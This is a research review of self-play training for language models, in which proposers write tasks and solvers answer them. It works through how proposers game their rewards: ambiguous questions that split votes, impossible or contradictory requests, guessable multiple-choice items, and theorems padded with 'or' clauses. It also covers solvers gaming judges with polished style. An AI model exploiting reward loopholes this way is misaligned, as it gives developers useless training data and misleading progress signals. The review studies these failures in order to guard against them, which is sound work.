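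For the leaky gate, Pu and colleagues calculate the index as 1 − ε. It is still 0.6 at ε = 0.40, where Python accuracy had collapsed. But Rad and colleagues' index measures how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, while the gate's index measures how well it separates valid tasks from invalid ones. Even if the gate rarely leaks, a broken program that gets through can have an answer key that rewards nothing useful. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a broken program in the pool can mislead the solver the same way every time.

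Mistakes that persist don't always cause a collapse either. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model about the same size as Pu and colleagues' on its own solutions to competitive-programming problems, and controlled how many of those solutions were correct. Accuracy rose by 7.39 points when all of them were correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. The gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions, with no sudden drop.

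That experiment had no proposer, so the errors couldn't change the next round's tasks. This fits Pu and colleagues' feedback explanation, but the experiment also differed from theirs in other ways. The model imitated solutions instead of learning from rewards, and the problems themselves were valid. A more direct test would freeze the proposer in Pu and colleagues' own setup, which would keep the leaks but remove the feedback through the proposer's training.

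### When valid tasks are not enough

The claim that a strict gate is sufficient is the more doubtful half of the argument. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. He and colleagues used a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers, which needed no gate. They rewarded a smaller model for matching its own majority answer, and even with the most stable settings they could find, it collapsed after around 1,000 steps. Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same collection, and its performance peaked between 400 and 600 steps, then declined. Training only on valid problems can evidently delay this kind of collapse without preventing it.

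He and colleagues found an exception. When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, performance stayed stable over 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. They suspect that a small set lets the model memorize particular answers without changing its behaviour more widely. This is little help to a developer who wants a proposer to keep supplying new tasks.

The claim that no reward can replace the gate applies only to the rewards that Pu and colleagues tried. They did not test the proposer reward in *More* (2026), which is zero for an invalid program or for one that the solver never gets right. Such a reward might teach the proposer to write fewer invalid programs, but the solver would still train on invalid ones in the meantime. The system also has to run the validity check to calculate this reward, so rejecting invalid programs takes no extra computation.

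Changing the solver's reward can prevent the self-agreement route in some cases. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for answers that were rare among the solver's attempts. They calculated that the bonus needs a weight above 1/log(G − 1) for G attempts, or about 0.37 for 16 attempts. On 500 mathematics problems, the bonus stopped the solver from settling on a single answer and kept the correct answer among its attempts for more problems, but it lowered the accuracy of individual attempts. It would not solve the problem of ambiguous Python programs, because a solver that varies its guesses about the order of a set still can't determine which order the executor recorded.

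### Valid answers to the wrong question

In Pu and colleagues' tasks, the solver sees the program itself, so a stable output is also the correct answer. Many useful tasks give the solver a written description instead, and a program can then run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) showed this with the same base model that Pu and colleagues used. They first trained it to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The proposer then wrote a one-sentence description and a matching program, and the solver saw only the description and an input. In the first round of one run, the program's output followed the misreading in all 431 tasks they could check. In four such runs, the solver trained on these answers was right at most 3% of the time on test questions where the two readings differ. When a copy of the model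 without the misreading wrote the programs for the answer key, the solver was right 23% to 58% of the time on those questions after three rounds.

A gate can also reject the very tasks from which the solver would learn most. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the model answered as though halves always rounded away from zero in 61% of its attempts. Chauhan and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the answer key, with two runs of each:

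| Answer key | Attempts with the rounding mistake after three rounds |
|---|---|
| The executor's output | 4% in both runs |
| The proposer's own answer, if the executor agrees | 16% and 19% |
| The proposer's own answer, unchecked | 67% and 42% |

In its first round, the second method discarded 63% of the tasks that exposed this mistake or a similar one about division, because the proposer often got them wrong too. The executor already had the right answers to those tasks, so correcting the answer key would have been better than rejecting them. Even the unchecked answers did not entrench the mistake in both runs, though the test lasted only three rounds.

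Pu and colleagues' strictest gate kept training stable, but the solver still stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was contributing new problems, then more slowly from replayed ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool. Most of the rest were the wrong difficulty for the solver, so letting in more invalid programs did not enlarge the pool in the runs that stayed stable. Pu and colleagues suggest changing the curriculum or periodically adding tasks from outside the loop.

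## Questions without a checkable answer: ambiguity, majority votes and model judges

When a task is to predict what a Python program returns, running the program supplies the correct answer and lets the system reject tasks with no stable answer. No program can supply the answer to an arbitrary word problem or decide whether a resignation letter is good. Systems that can't check answers by running code usually use language models, often the solver itself, to supply answers and filter tasks.

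### A reward for split votes

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose questions Li and colleagues audited, relies entirely on the solver's own answers for its labels. It starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. After a filter removes some questions, the solver trains on the rest for 15 steps, earning 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

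The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one:

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This uncertainty reward peaks at 1 when half the answers match and falls to zero when all of them do. The system subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

Huang and colleagues call p the solver's "empirical accuracy", but the formula doesn't use the correct answer. Their theoretical argument doesn't use it either. They cite a lower bound on how far the current solver is from an optimal one, which is proportional to p(1 − p) and therefore highest when p is one half. "Optimal" here means optimal for the reward, which measures agreement with the vote. The result therefore shows that an evenly split question can move the solver a long way, but not that it moves the solver towards the right answer.

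Consider the question "How many multiples of 7 lie between 14 and 70?" The answer is 9 if the endpoints count and 7 if they don't. A solver that counts perfectly can still split its vote:

| Question | Ten answers | Proposer's reward | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7 correct, 3 different mistakes | 0.6 | Correct |
| Fair but harder | 5 correct, 5 different mistakes | 1 | Correct |
| Fair, with a common trap | 5 with the same mistake, 3 correct, 2 others | 1 | Wrong |
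| Two equally natural readings | 5 for each reading | 1 | Decided by a tie-break |

The ambiguous question earns no more reward than the harder fair one, so the formula doesn't favour ambiguity itself. But the fair question loses its reward as the solver improves, while the ambiguous one can keep splitting the vote.

Ten answers often don't split exactly evenly, which narrows the gap. A question with two equally likely readings earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.58 for a fair question that the solver has a 70% chance of answering correctly.

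Suppose the vote on the multiples of 7 question goes six to four in favor of counting the endpoints. Training then teaches the solver a convention and doesn't improve its counting, as with the earlier question about seating four people around a table. If the vote on the next question of this type goes the other way, the two updates roughly cancel.

Unlike a random test, an ambiguous question stops earning the proposer a reward once the solver settles on one reading, such as always counting the endpoints, because the vote no longer splits. The proposer then has to find a different ambiguity, but ordinary language has plenty of them. R-Zero's prompt includes an instruction to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, but no instruction to make sure each problem has only one reading.

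### How selection concentrates flaws

Suppose 5% of a proposer's questions are flawed, and the solver fails 90% of the flawed questions and 20% of the fair ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it fails 45 flawed and 190 fair ones. If a developer keeps only those 235, 19% of the kept questions are flawed, almost four times the original share.

R-Zero's filter keeps a question if between 3 and 7 of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. (Li and colleagues give the upper limit as 80%.) Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also improves quality, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question. However, a question with two equally likely readings gives 5, 6 or 7 matching answers 89% of the time, and so passes. Even one with five equally likely readings passes 99% of the time, because at least three of the ten answers nearly always agree.

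Fair questions pass less often, and their chances drop as the solver improves. The figures below assume that 5% of the proposer's questions have two equally likely readings and that the solver's mistakes on fair questions all differ:

| Solver's accuracy on fair questions | Fair questions that pass | Ambiguous questions that pass | Ambiguous share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 89% | 7% |
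| 90% | 7% | 89% | 40% |

In this example, the ambiguous share rises from 7% to 40% even though the proposer doesn't change. A proposer that wrote harder fair questions as the solver improved would prevent much of this rise.

The filter still helped in R-Zero. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. They suggest that the filter helped by keeping out ambiguous and badly posed questions. But it also removes questions that are too easy or much too hard, which could explain the benefit just as well.

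### What R-Zero's data show

Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 (49.9 in another of the paper's tables). A solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer reached 45.0, so training the proposer appears to have helped. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 53.7 with a trained proposer and 52.1 with an untrained one.

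The improvement didn't last. The 4-billion-parameter model fell to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first. Meanwhile, the pseudo-labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing them with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They also tried a version in which one network played both roles:

| Round | Separate networks, graded by GPT-4o | Separate networks, graded by Gemini | One shared network |
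|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 33% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 34% |

The fall would occur if the proposer were learning to write ambiguous questions, but it would also occur if the questions were only getting harder, because the majority is wrong more often on harder questions. The graders' verdicts don't show which explanation is right. GPT-4o also has to choose one reading of an ambiguous question, so it will sometimes disagree with the pseudo-label even though both answers are defensible.

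Huang and colleagues have evidence that the questions became harder. The first-round solver's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third's. But agreement would also fall if the questions became more ambiguous. Li and colleagues audited the questions themselves, which comes closer to measuring ambiguity, though their audit also counted other defects.

A developer could tell ambiguous questions from hard ones by rewriting the questions that split the vote. A stronger model would list the possible readings of each question and write a separate version for each reading. If the solver gives the same answer almost every time within each version but different answers across versions, the original was ambiguous. If its answers still vary within every version, the question is hard.

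It is also unclear how much the bad labels contributed to the later drop in scores. Huang and colleagues argue that they weren't the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training only on self-written data reduces diversity or amplifies the model's biases. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because a small model may be more sensitive to wrong labels. Li and colleagues' experiment with repaired questions is stronger evidence that invalid questions do harm. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that declining label accuracy is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

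### Disagreement among several solvers

A single solver can be confidently wrong, and it then gives the proposer no reward for exposing the mistake. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, address this by adding a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two are copies of the same trained model, one with a higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes its answers more varied. The third is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each answers ten times and contributes its most common answer. The proposer's reward is

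r = min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5D − repetition penalty

where p is the share of all 30 answers that match the most common one. D is 0 if the three solvers' favourite answers are the same, about 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three differ.

The disagreement term strengthens the incentive to write ambiguous problems. The answer to the seating problem is 24, 6 or 3, depending on which arrangements count as the same. If each solver consistently uses a different reading, then p is one third and D is 1, so the proposer earns 0.83 before any penalty. A fair problem that each solver gets right in half its attempts earns 0.5. Without the disagreement term, the fair problem would earn more than the seating problem.

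The proposer can also exploit differences in ability between the models. If Llama always makes the same mistake on a question that the other two always get right, the proposer earns 0.62, although the model in training has nothing to learn from the question. The filter on the solver's questions may remove such questions, but the proposer would still be rewarded for writing them.

Disagreement rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches of training, while the first term stayed near 0.20. The proposer may well have learned to write questions that divide the solvers. Selvendran and Zhang interpret the rise as a sign that the questions were getting closer to the limits of the solvers' abilities, but they didn't check the labels or whether the questions were clear.

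The resulting solver scored 1.34 points higher than a first-round R-Zero solver on the average of three competition-mathematics tests, and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The new method ran an additional round of proposer training, so some of the gain may come from that round rather than from the disagreement reward. Selvendran and Zhang tested only one round with the new reward, so it is unknown whether the reward delays the decline seen in R-Zero.

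Disagreement between models may be more useful for filtering questions than for setting rewards. When solvers give different answers, each with high confidence, that is a good reason to check whether the question can be read in more than one way before training on it.

### A validator with a confidence score

Another approach is to have a model inspect the question itself. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, built a system called COSE in which one network plays four roles. Besides the proposer and solver, there is a validator that scores the quality of each question and a judge that scores each answer. The proposer's reward for a correctly formatted question is

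r = (v + 4p(1 − p)) / 2

where v is the validator's score and p is the judge's average score for the solver's answers, both between 0 and 1. The second term is highest when p is 0.5.

Adding the two terms lets difficulty make up for poor quality. A question with a quality score of 0.3 that the solver gets right half the time earns 0.65, slightly more than the 0.63 earned by a clear question with a score of 0.9 that the solver gets right 90% of the time. The validator discards questions that score below a cutoff, so this is possible only above that cutoff.

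A bigger risk is that the validator overlooks the ambiguity. It shares a network with the proposer, so it may miss the same second reading that the proposer missed. An ambiguous question that looks clear could then earn the full reward of 1 if the solver's answers split evenly between the two readings. The judge may not prevent this, because it has no answer key and may accept one reading and reject the other.

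COSE tries to limit the damage by giving uncertain verdicts less influence on training. It measures confidence from how concentrated the network's probabilities are at each token, or piece of text, that the validator or judge writes. For each token,

c = 1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. COSE averages c over the whole verdict. It then multiplies the question's quality score by both models' confidence to set the weight of each solver update, with a minimum of 0.1.

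In one of the paper's examples, a 240-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks at 4 litres a minute. The solver correctly finds the net rate of 8 litres a minute but then divides 240 by 12, so it answers 20 minutes instead of 30. The judge scores this answer 0.55 with a confidence of 0.31, which reduces the example's weight to the minimum. A clean example gets a weight of 0.67.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the formula. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge that split its probability evenly among ten tokens at every step would still have a confidence of 0.81. A confidence of 0.31 would require an even split among about 3,700 tokens. Real verdicts would probably all have a confidence close to 1, so the quality score would determine most of the weight.

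Even a better measure would not fully solve ambiguity, because a judge that detects only one reading of a question can still give a confident verdict. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that confident verdicts can be wrong on ambiguous questions and that repeated training can reinforce these errors. They don't report how often this happened.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters reportedly rose from 30% to 82.67% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 46.6% to 86.5% on the average of ten general reasoning tests. A small language model graded those answers. On programming tests, which are scored by running the code, the trained model gained only 4.2 points. This contrast is a reason to doubt the size of the other gains, although the training may have helped less with programming.

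Removing confidence weighting lowered this model's mathematics average from 79.6% to 69.3%. The weight also includes the validator's quality score, so the drop may not show that confidence itself helped.

### A judge that trains with the solver

*J-Zero* covers tasks with no single correct answer, such as planning a family trip or explaining a signal-processing method to a software engineer. Its judge scores each response between 0 and 1, and the proposer's reward for a correctly formatted task is

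r = max(0, 1 − average score − repetition penalty)

This is close to rewarding failure alone, which in the maze experiments led to mazes with walled-off goals. The equivalent here is a request that nobody could satisfy, such as a one-sentence history of Rome that covers every emperor in detail. If every response scores 0.1, the proposer gets a reward of 0.9.

The solver has some protection from impossible requests, because the system trains it only on the tasks whose scores vary most between responses. If every response to an impossible request scores 0.1, the scores don't vary and the system would drop the request. But this selection doesn't change the proposer's reward, so the proposer could keep writing impossible requests, leaving fewer useful tasks to choose from.

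A contradictory request could earn the proposer a high reward and still be selected. Suppose a task asks for a summary that is both brief and exhaustive, and the judge gives long responses 0.5 and short ones 0.1. If half the responses are long and half are short, the average is 0.3, so the proposer earns 0.7, and the scores vary enough for the task to be selected. The solver then learns which of the two demands earns the higher score.

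The solver can also outgrow a fixed judge. J-Zero therefore trains the judge in every round on pairs of responses, without using the judge's own scores to decide which response is better. In half the pairs, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer tasks. In the other half, a response assembled from answers to subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

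These assumptions were unreliable at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the responses from the first round, it preferred the solver's over the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but preferred the assembled response only 21.1% of the time. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, only about 55% of its training labels matched Opus's preferences. The assembled responses won more than half their comparisons from the fourth round on, and later about 70% to 80%. Over the same period, the solver's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

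Training the judge nevertheless seems to have helped. The solver averaged 37.6 overall with the trained judge and 34.5 with a frozen one, and the two runs diverged only after the third round. With the trained judge, scores kept improving for ten rounds. The gains were much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose overall average rose only from 30.6 to 31.7.

The judge also became somewhat harder to fool with style. On test pairs in which the better response was written more plainly than the worse one, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. A model can game a judge that favors polished writing by producing fluent responses with serious flaws. However, these pairs did not test whether the judge could recognize an impossible request, and the study did not measure how many of the proposer's tasks were well posed.

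J-Zero's judge began as an off-the-shelf model already trained on preference data, so the system had some outside information about quality from the start. "Zero data" means that no outside tasks or labels were added during self-play.

### Answers hidden in documents

Documents can supply answers that don't depend on a vote. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question and its answer based on the passage. The solver sees only the question. Some questions have four answer options, while others ask for a number, an expression or a short piece of text.

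The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, which is s(1 − s) for a solve rate of s:

r = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

It reaches 1 when the solver succeeds half the time. A question in the wrong format earns −0.1.

Multiple-choice questions make this reward easy to exploit. The proposer could ask which of four figures a particular report gave for its sample size, and the solver would have to guess. If two of its eight guesses are right, the proposer earns 0.82. The average reward for such a question is 0.68, compared with 0.91 for a question the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A free-form version would earn almost nothing, since the solver would nearly always fail.

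The document also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The system counts a question as valid if it has the correct format and the program can read it. The proposer extracts the answer, and the procedure doesn't separately check it against the document. The proposer could misread the document or ask a question that makes sense only to someone who has read it, although its prompt asks for questions that the solver can answer without the document.

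A developer could catch some of these cases by giving the document to a second copy of the solver. If that copy can't find the recorded answer, the question or the answer is probably faulty. If it finds it easily but the solver without the document does no better than chance, the question probably tests recall of an obscure fact.

The paper's examples are more encouraging. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The problem gave one distance and all the sizes except the Sun's diameter, and the solver had to work out the other distance using proportions. Solving it takes reasoning as well as recall.

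Documents also appear to have improved the results. A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.9% across mathematics and general reasoning tests with documents and 40.7% without them. In a separate comparison of proposer rewards, all with documents, the scores were as follows:

| Proposer's reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*'s reward for a low solve rate | 40.7% |
| Same reward for every task that is sometimes solved | 41.4% |
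| R-Zero's reward for a split vote | 43.6% |
| SPICE's reward for variance | 44.9% |

The two rewards that peak at an even split did best. The difference between their results is harder to interpret, because both favour questions of medium difficulty and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

As in R-Zero, the questions became harder for a fixed solver, whose success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer trained. The researchers didn't report how many of the later questions were faulty or could only be answered by guessing.

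### Answers from a graph

*SPARK* (Park, Kim and Choi, 2026) replaces the passage with a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the links between them. The graph covers scientific papers. Its items include claims, figures and tables, and its links record, for example, which figure supports which claim. The system chooses a path through the graph, and the proposer turns it into a question, which is all the solver sees. The last item on the path supplies the answer.

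This gives the proposer less control over the answer, but the question can still be ambiguous. If several experiments support a claim, "Which experiment supports this claim?" has several correct answers, and the path leads to only one of them. The graph can also be wrong, because a model decides whether one item supports or contradicts another, and the system connects concepts across papers when their text is similar enough.

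One term in the reward is meant to check that a question follows real links in the graph. But the formula checks the path the system has already extracted from the graph, not the wording of the question, so as written it would normally give every question full marks, including one that misdescribes the path. Park and colleagues report better results with this term than without it, so their code may do something the formula leaves out.

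SPARK makes questions harder by using longer paths and choosing more of the link types that the solver got wrong in the previous round, rather than through the incentive for difficulty that the other systems use. In its stated objective, the total reward rises when the solver answers correctly, which could encourage the proposer to give away the answer in the question.

That choice can concentrate errors in the same way as selecting questions by failure. If the graph often wrongly records that one result contradicts another, the solver will tend to fail questions about contradictions, and the system will then generate more of those questions. Park and colleagues describe a countermeasure that lowers the system's confidence in links that repeatedly lead to wrong answers and eventually removes them. It could also remove correct links if the questions they lead to are hard.

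They tested the solver on 450 questions about 50 papers, with 150 questions for each path length:

| Links between the start and the answer | Original model | After SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 60.3% |

The gain was largest on the longest paths, but each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the pattern is uncertain. A larger model wrote the test questions from graphs that the same method had built, and experts reviewed the questions. The gains may partly reflect practice with this type of question. Park and colleagues did not test whether the proposer learned to exploit its reward.

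## Valid tasks that teach nothing: evidence from theorem proving

Formal theorem proving has no ambiguous questions and needs no votes or model judges to decide whether an answer is right. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the proof checker decides, and the proposer can't get a wrong proof accepted. Gaming still happens because the proposer chooses which theorems the solver practises on, so faulty verifiers can't be the only cause.

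*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) was an early attempt to keep those theorems useful. Its proposer starts from a theorem the solver has already proved, writes a new one, and earns reward if the current solver can prove it only occasionally. The starting theorem gives the proposer real mathematics to work from, and the low success rate favours theorems at the edge of the solver's ability. But a new theorem can meet both conditions without helping the solver prove the theorems it still can't.

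### A reward with two factors

In Self-Guided Self-Play, Bailey and colleagues start from the unproved theorems instead. Their targets are 3,323 theorems that software translated into Lean from ordinary mathematics problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. Such translations are often wrong, so they removed theorems that an existing model could disprove or that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. They also removed easy ones. They told GPT-5 mini to count theorems with contradictory assumptions as provable, so some of the remaining targets may be meaningless.

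The system has three roles, a solver, a proposer and a guide, which all start as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one related but simpler theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. The guide scores each new theorem by comparing it with its target. The solver and proposer train separately, and the guide stays fixed.

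The proposer's reward is D × Q, where D measures difficulty and Q is the guide's score:

D = 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0 or s is among the highest 30% in the round

Q = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, Q is zero regardless of the other scores. The system then rescales the rewards within each round to lie between 0 and 1.

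Here are some made-up examples, before rescaling and assuming that none has a solve rate in the top 30%:

| Proposed theorem | Solve rate | D | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, with a simple conclusion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Directly useful and simple, but easier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated to the target, but simple | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
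| Related, but with a very complex conclusion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Directly useful, but never proved | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Multiplying the two scores means that a theorem with a guide score of zero earns nothing, however hard it is. COSE doesn't have this property because it adds quality and difficulty. Even when the scores are multiplied, though, difficulty can make up for a mediocre guide score. In the table, an unrelated theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns as much as a directly useful one that it proves half the time.

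### Theorems joined by "or"

The main run produced more than 6 billion tokens and went through the targets over 230 times. Bailey and colleagues describe it as much longer than earlier self-play experiments. They then repeated the training without the guide's score, so the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. The proposer still received an unproved target each time it wrote a theorem.

Without the guide, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions made of several claims joined by "or". The share of its theorems with such conclusions rose to over 80%, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the targets. With the guide, both the share and the average length stayed close to those of the targets.

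The collapse came after the model had produced about 4 million outputs. At the same time, the proposer began to supply many more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from, so a developer who counted usable training problems would have thought the loop was improving.

Some theorems need an "or". If x² = 4, for example, then x = 2 or x = −2. But "or" also offers an easy way to make a simple theorem look hard. Suppose the proposer writes:

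If x² = 4, then x = 7, or x³ = 5, or x² + 1 = 5, or x > 10.

The theorem is true because the third claim follows from the assumption by adding 1 to both sides. Proving any one of the four claims would prove the theorem, but the other three are false, so the solver has to find the third. If it picks a claim at random and can always prove the third, its solve rate is 0.25 and the difficulty score is 0.75. Practice at picking a true claim out of a list of irrelevant ones is unlikely to help with a target that has a single conclusion.

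This trick is also safe for the proposer. Many ways of making a theorem harder, such as dropping an assumption or strengthening the conclusion, can make it false, and a false theorem earns no reward. Adding another claim to the conclusion with "or" can't make a true theorem false. If the proposer can't determine whether n is 3, 4 or 5, it can even write a theorem concluding that n is one of the three. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for theorems becoming more complex and more often provable at the same time. If the solver learns to find the right claim, the proposer can add more claims, much as the tunnel-vision challenger adds digits to a multiplication problem.

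In one example from late in training, the two proposers started from the same target about the sides of a triangle. The proposer trained with the guide wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths. This is useful because a proof of the target has to handle different orders as separate cases. The proposer trained without the guide wrote a convoluted statement full of "or"s.

### How much the guide helped

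To compare versions, Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the number of generations, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid is the midpoint of the curve and B controls its steepness. A is the asymptote, the share that the solver would approach with unlimited training if the curve continued to hold.

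| Version | How the proposer works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Sees an unproved target, trains on difficulty and guide score | Asymptote of 67.1% |
| No guide | Sees an unproved target, trains on difficulty alone | Asymptote of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Sees an unproved target, never trains | Better than plain reinforcement learning, worse than no guide |
| No target | Sees a fixed general prompt, trains on difficulty alone | No better than plain reinforcement learning |
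| Plain reinforcement learning | No proposer, the solver trains only on the targets | Asymptote 7% below the full system |

The guide's advantage of 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems, is weak evidence because both asymptotes are uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If each asymptote has an independent error of about 1.1 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the advantage itself. Leaving out the last 30% of the full system's data also lowered its asymptote by 1.6%. Neither check measures how much the result would change if the whole training run were repeated.

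The full system was ahead at every point in training, which is somewhat better evidence. But an early lead tends to last, because a theorem, once proved, counts as proved for the rest of the run. The lead also began before the supply of "or" theorems rose sharply, so their spread can't be the only reason for it.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the proposer's theorems degenerated, but much weaker evidence that the solver proved far fewer targets as a result. The effect may have been small because the solver kept training on the targets throughout. Useless theorems wasted some of its training, but their proofs were correct, so they did not teach it wrong answers.

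Showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more than using the guide. The "no guide" and "no target" versions use the same reward and differ only in the proposer's prompt, but only "no guide" clearly beat plain reinforcement learning. Without a target, the proposer wrote many difficult but provable theorems that did not improve results on the target set.

The frozen proposer's result is a reason not to remove the proposer's reward just because it can be gamed. A frozen proposer can't learn to pad its theorems, but the solver ran out of useful theorems to train on. Training the proposer on difficulty alone gave better results over the whole run, even though the proposer eventually collapsed.

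The solver's training method can also deprive the proposer of reward. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. The solver's eight attempts at each problem soon became nearly identical, so they tended to all pass or all fail. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and stopped learning. The full system then did no better than CISPO without a proposer. The default method, which trains only on correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of at most 0.5, kept the attempts varied.

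With that method, the solver proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never proved, though it had about twice as many generations to do so. It also overtook a rerun of *STP* after about a million generations. After 200 rounds, it had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the starting model did in four attempts at each. This last comparison favors the smaller solver, which had made 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. All these results are for the targets themselves, so it is unclear how much the solver improved at other theorems.

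Bailey and colleagues also found that the solver trained on more of the theorems written for a target as it got closer to proving that target. This would happen if the theorems were useful stepping stones, but also if the proposer got better over time at writing theorems of the right difficulty. The proposer's difficulty reward did rise during the run.

### A guide written from past failures

The guide worked partly because people had already seen how the proposer fails. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the theorems it produced, and changed the guide's prompt to penalize the flaws they found. Under the final prompt, a conclusion with three or more largely unrelated claims joined by "or" gets the highest complexity score, a score that makes Q zero.

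The low share of "or" theorems under the guide is therefore close to what its instructions require, so it isn't independent evidence that a language model can recognize a useful theorem. A short program that penalized long conclusions and unrelated "or" clauses might have achieved some of the same benefit. The ablations can't rule this out because they remove the guide's whole score, never just its relevance score.

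The guide may also have learned some of its judgement from a larger model. The model in training followed the required format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained the guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini.

A proposer in another field, or in a longer run, could find a type of padding that the prompt doesn't mention. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and they suggest training the guide on data about which proposed theorems soon led to a proof of their target. *CompassPlay* uses the same theorems to test rewards based on the solver's training gradients.

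### Hard programming problems as goalposts

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) builds on *Absolute Zero* and applies a similar idea to programming. The researchers took 601 contest problems and kept 146 that their 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 100 attempts, either before training or at any saved point in several reinforcement learning runs. An *Absolute Zero* model had not solved them either. They call these problems goalposts.

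The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, which the system accepts if the solve rate p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder version of this variant, with an accepted solve rate between 0.1 and 0.5. It doesn't see the goalpost during this second step, because Jana and colleagues wanted it to raise the difficulty gradually and not copy details from the original. Within the accepted ranges, the rewards are

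r_easier = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

r_harder = 10p × [(1 − p) / 0.9]⁹

The first reward peaks at p = 0.5 and the second at p = 0.1. Neither reward measures whether the new problem is related to the goalpost. Only the prompt connects the two, as in Self-Guided Self-Play without the guide.

One goalpost is to find how many cells a man in iron armour can reach on a grid where nearby magnets stop him from moving. The proposer's easier variant, finding the largest connected group of open cells in a maze, keeps the central idea. In its harder variant, the grid "may have diagonal connections" and "additional complex patterns of walls". The diagonals change the problem slightly, but more complicated walls don't require a new idea.

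Jana and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found that the model often borrowed a problem's setting instead of its underlying concept and often made problems harder by adding constraints. The system checks that new problems differ from earlier ones, but not that they help with the goalpost.

They tested the solver on 216 later contest problems:

| Training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
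|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
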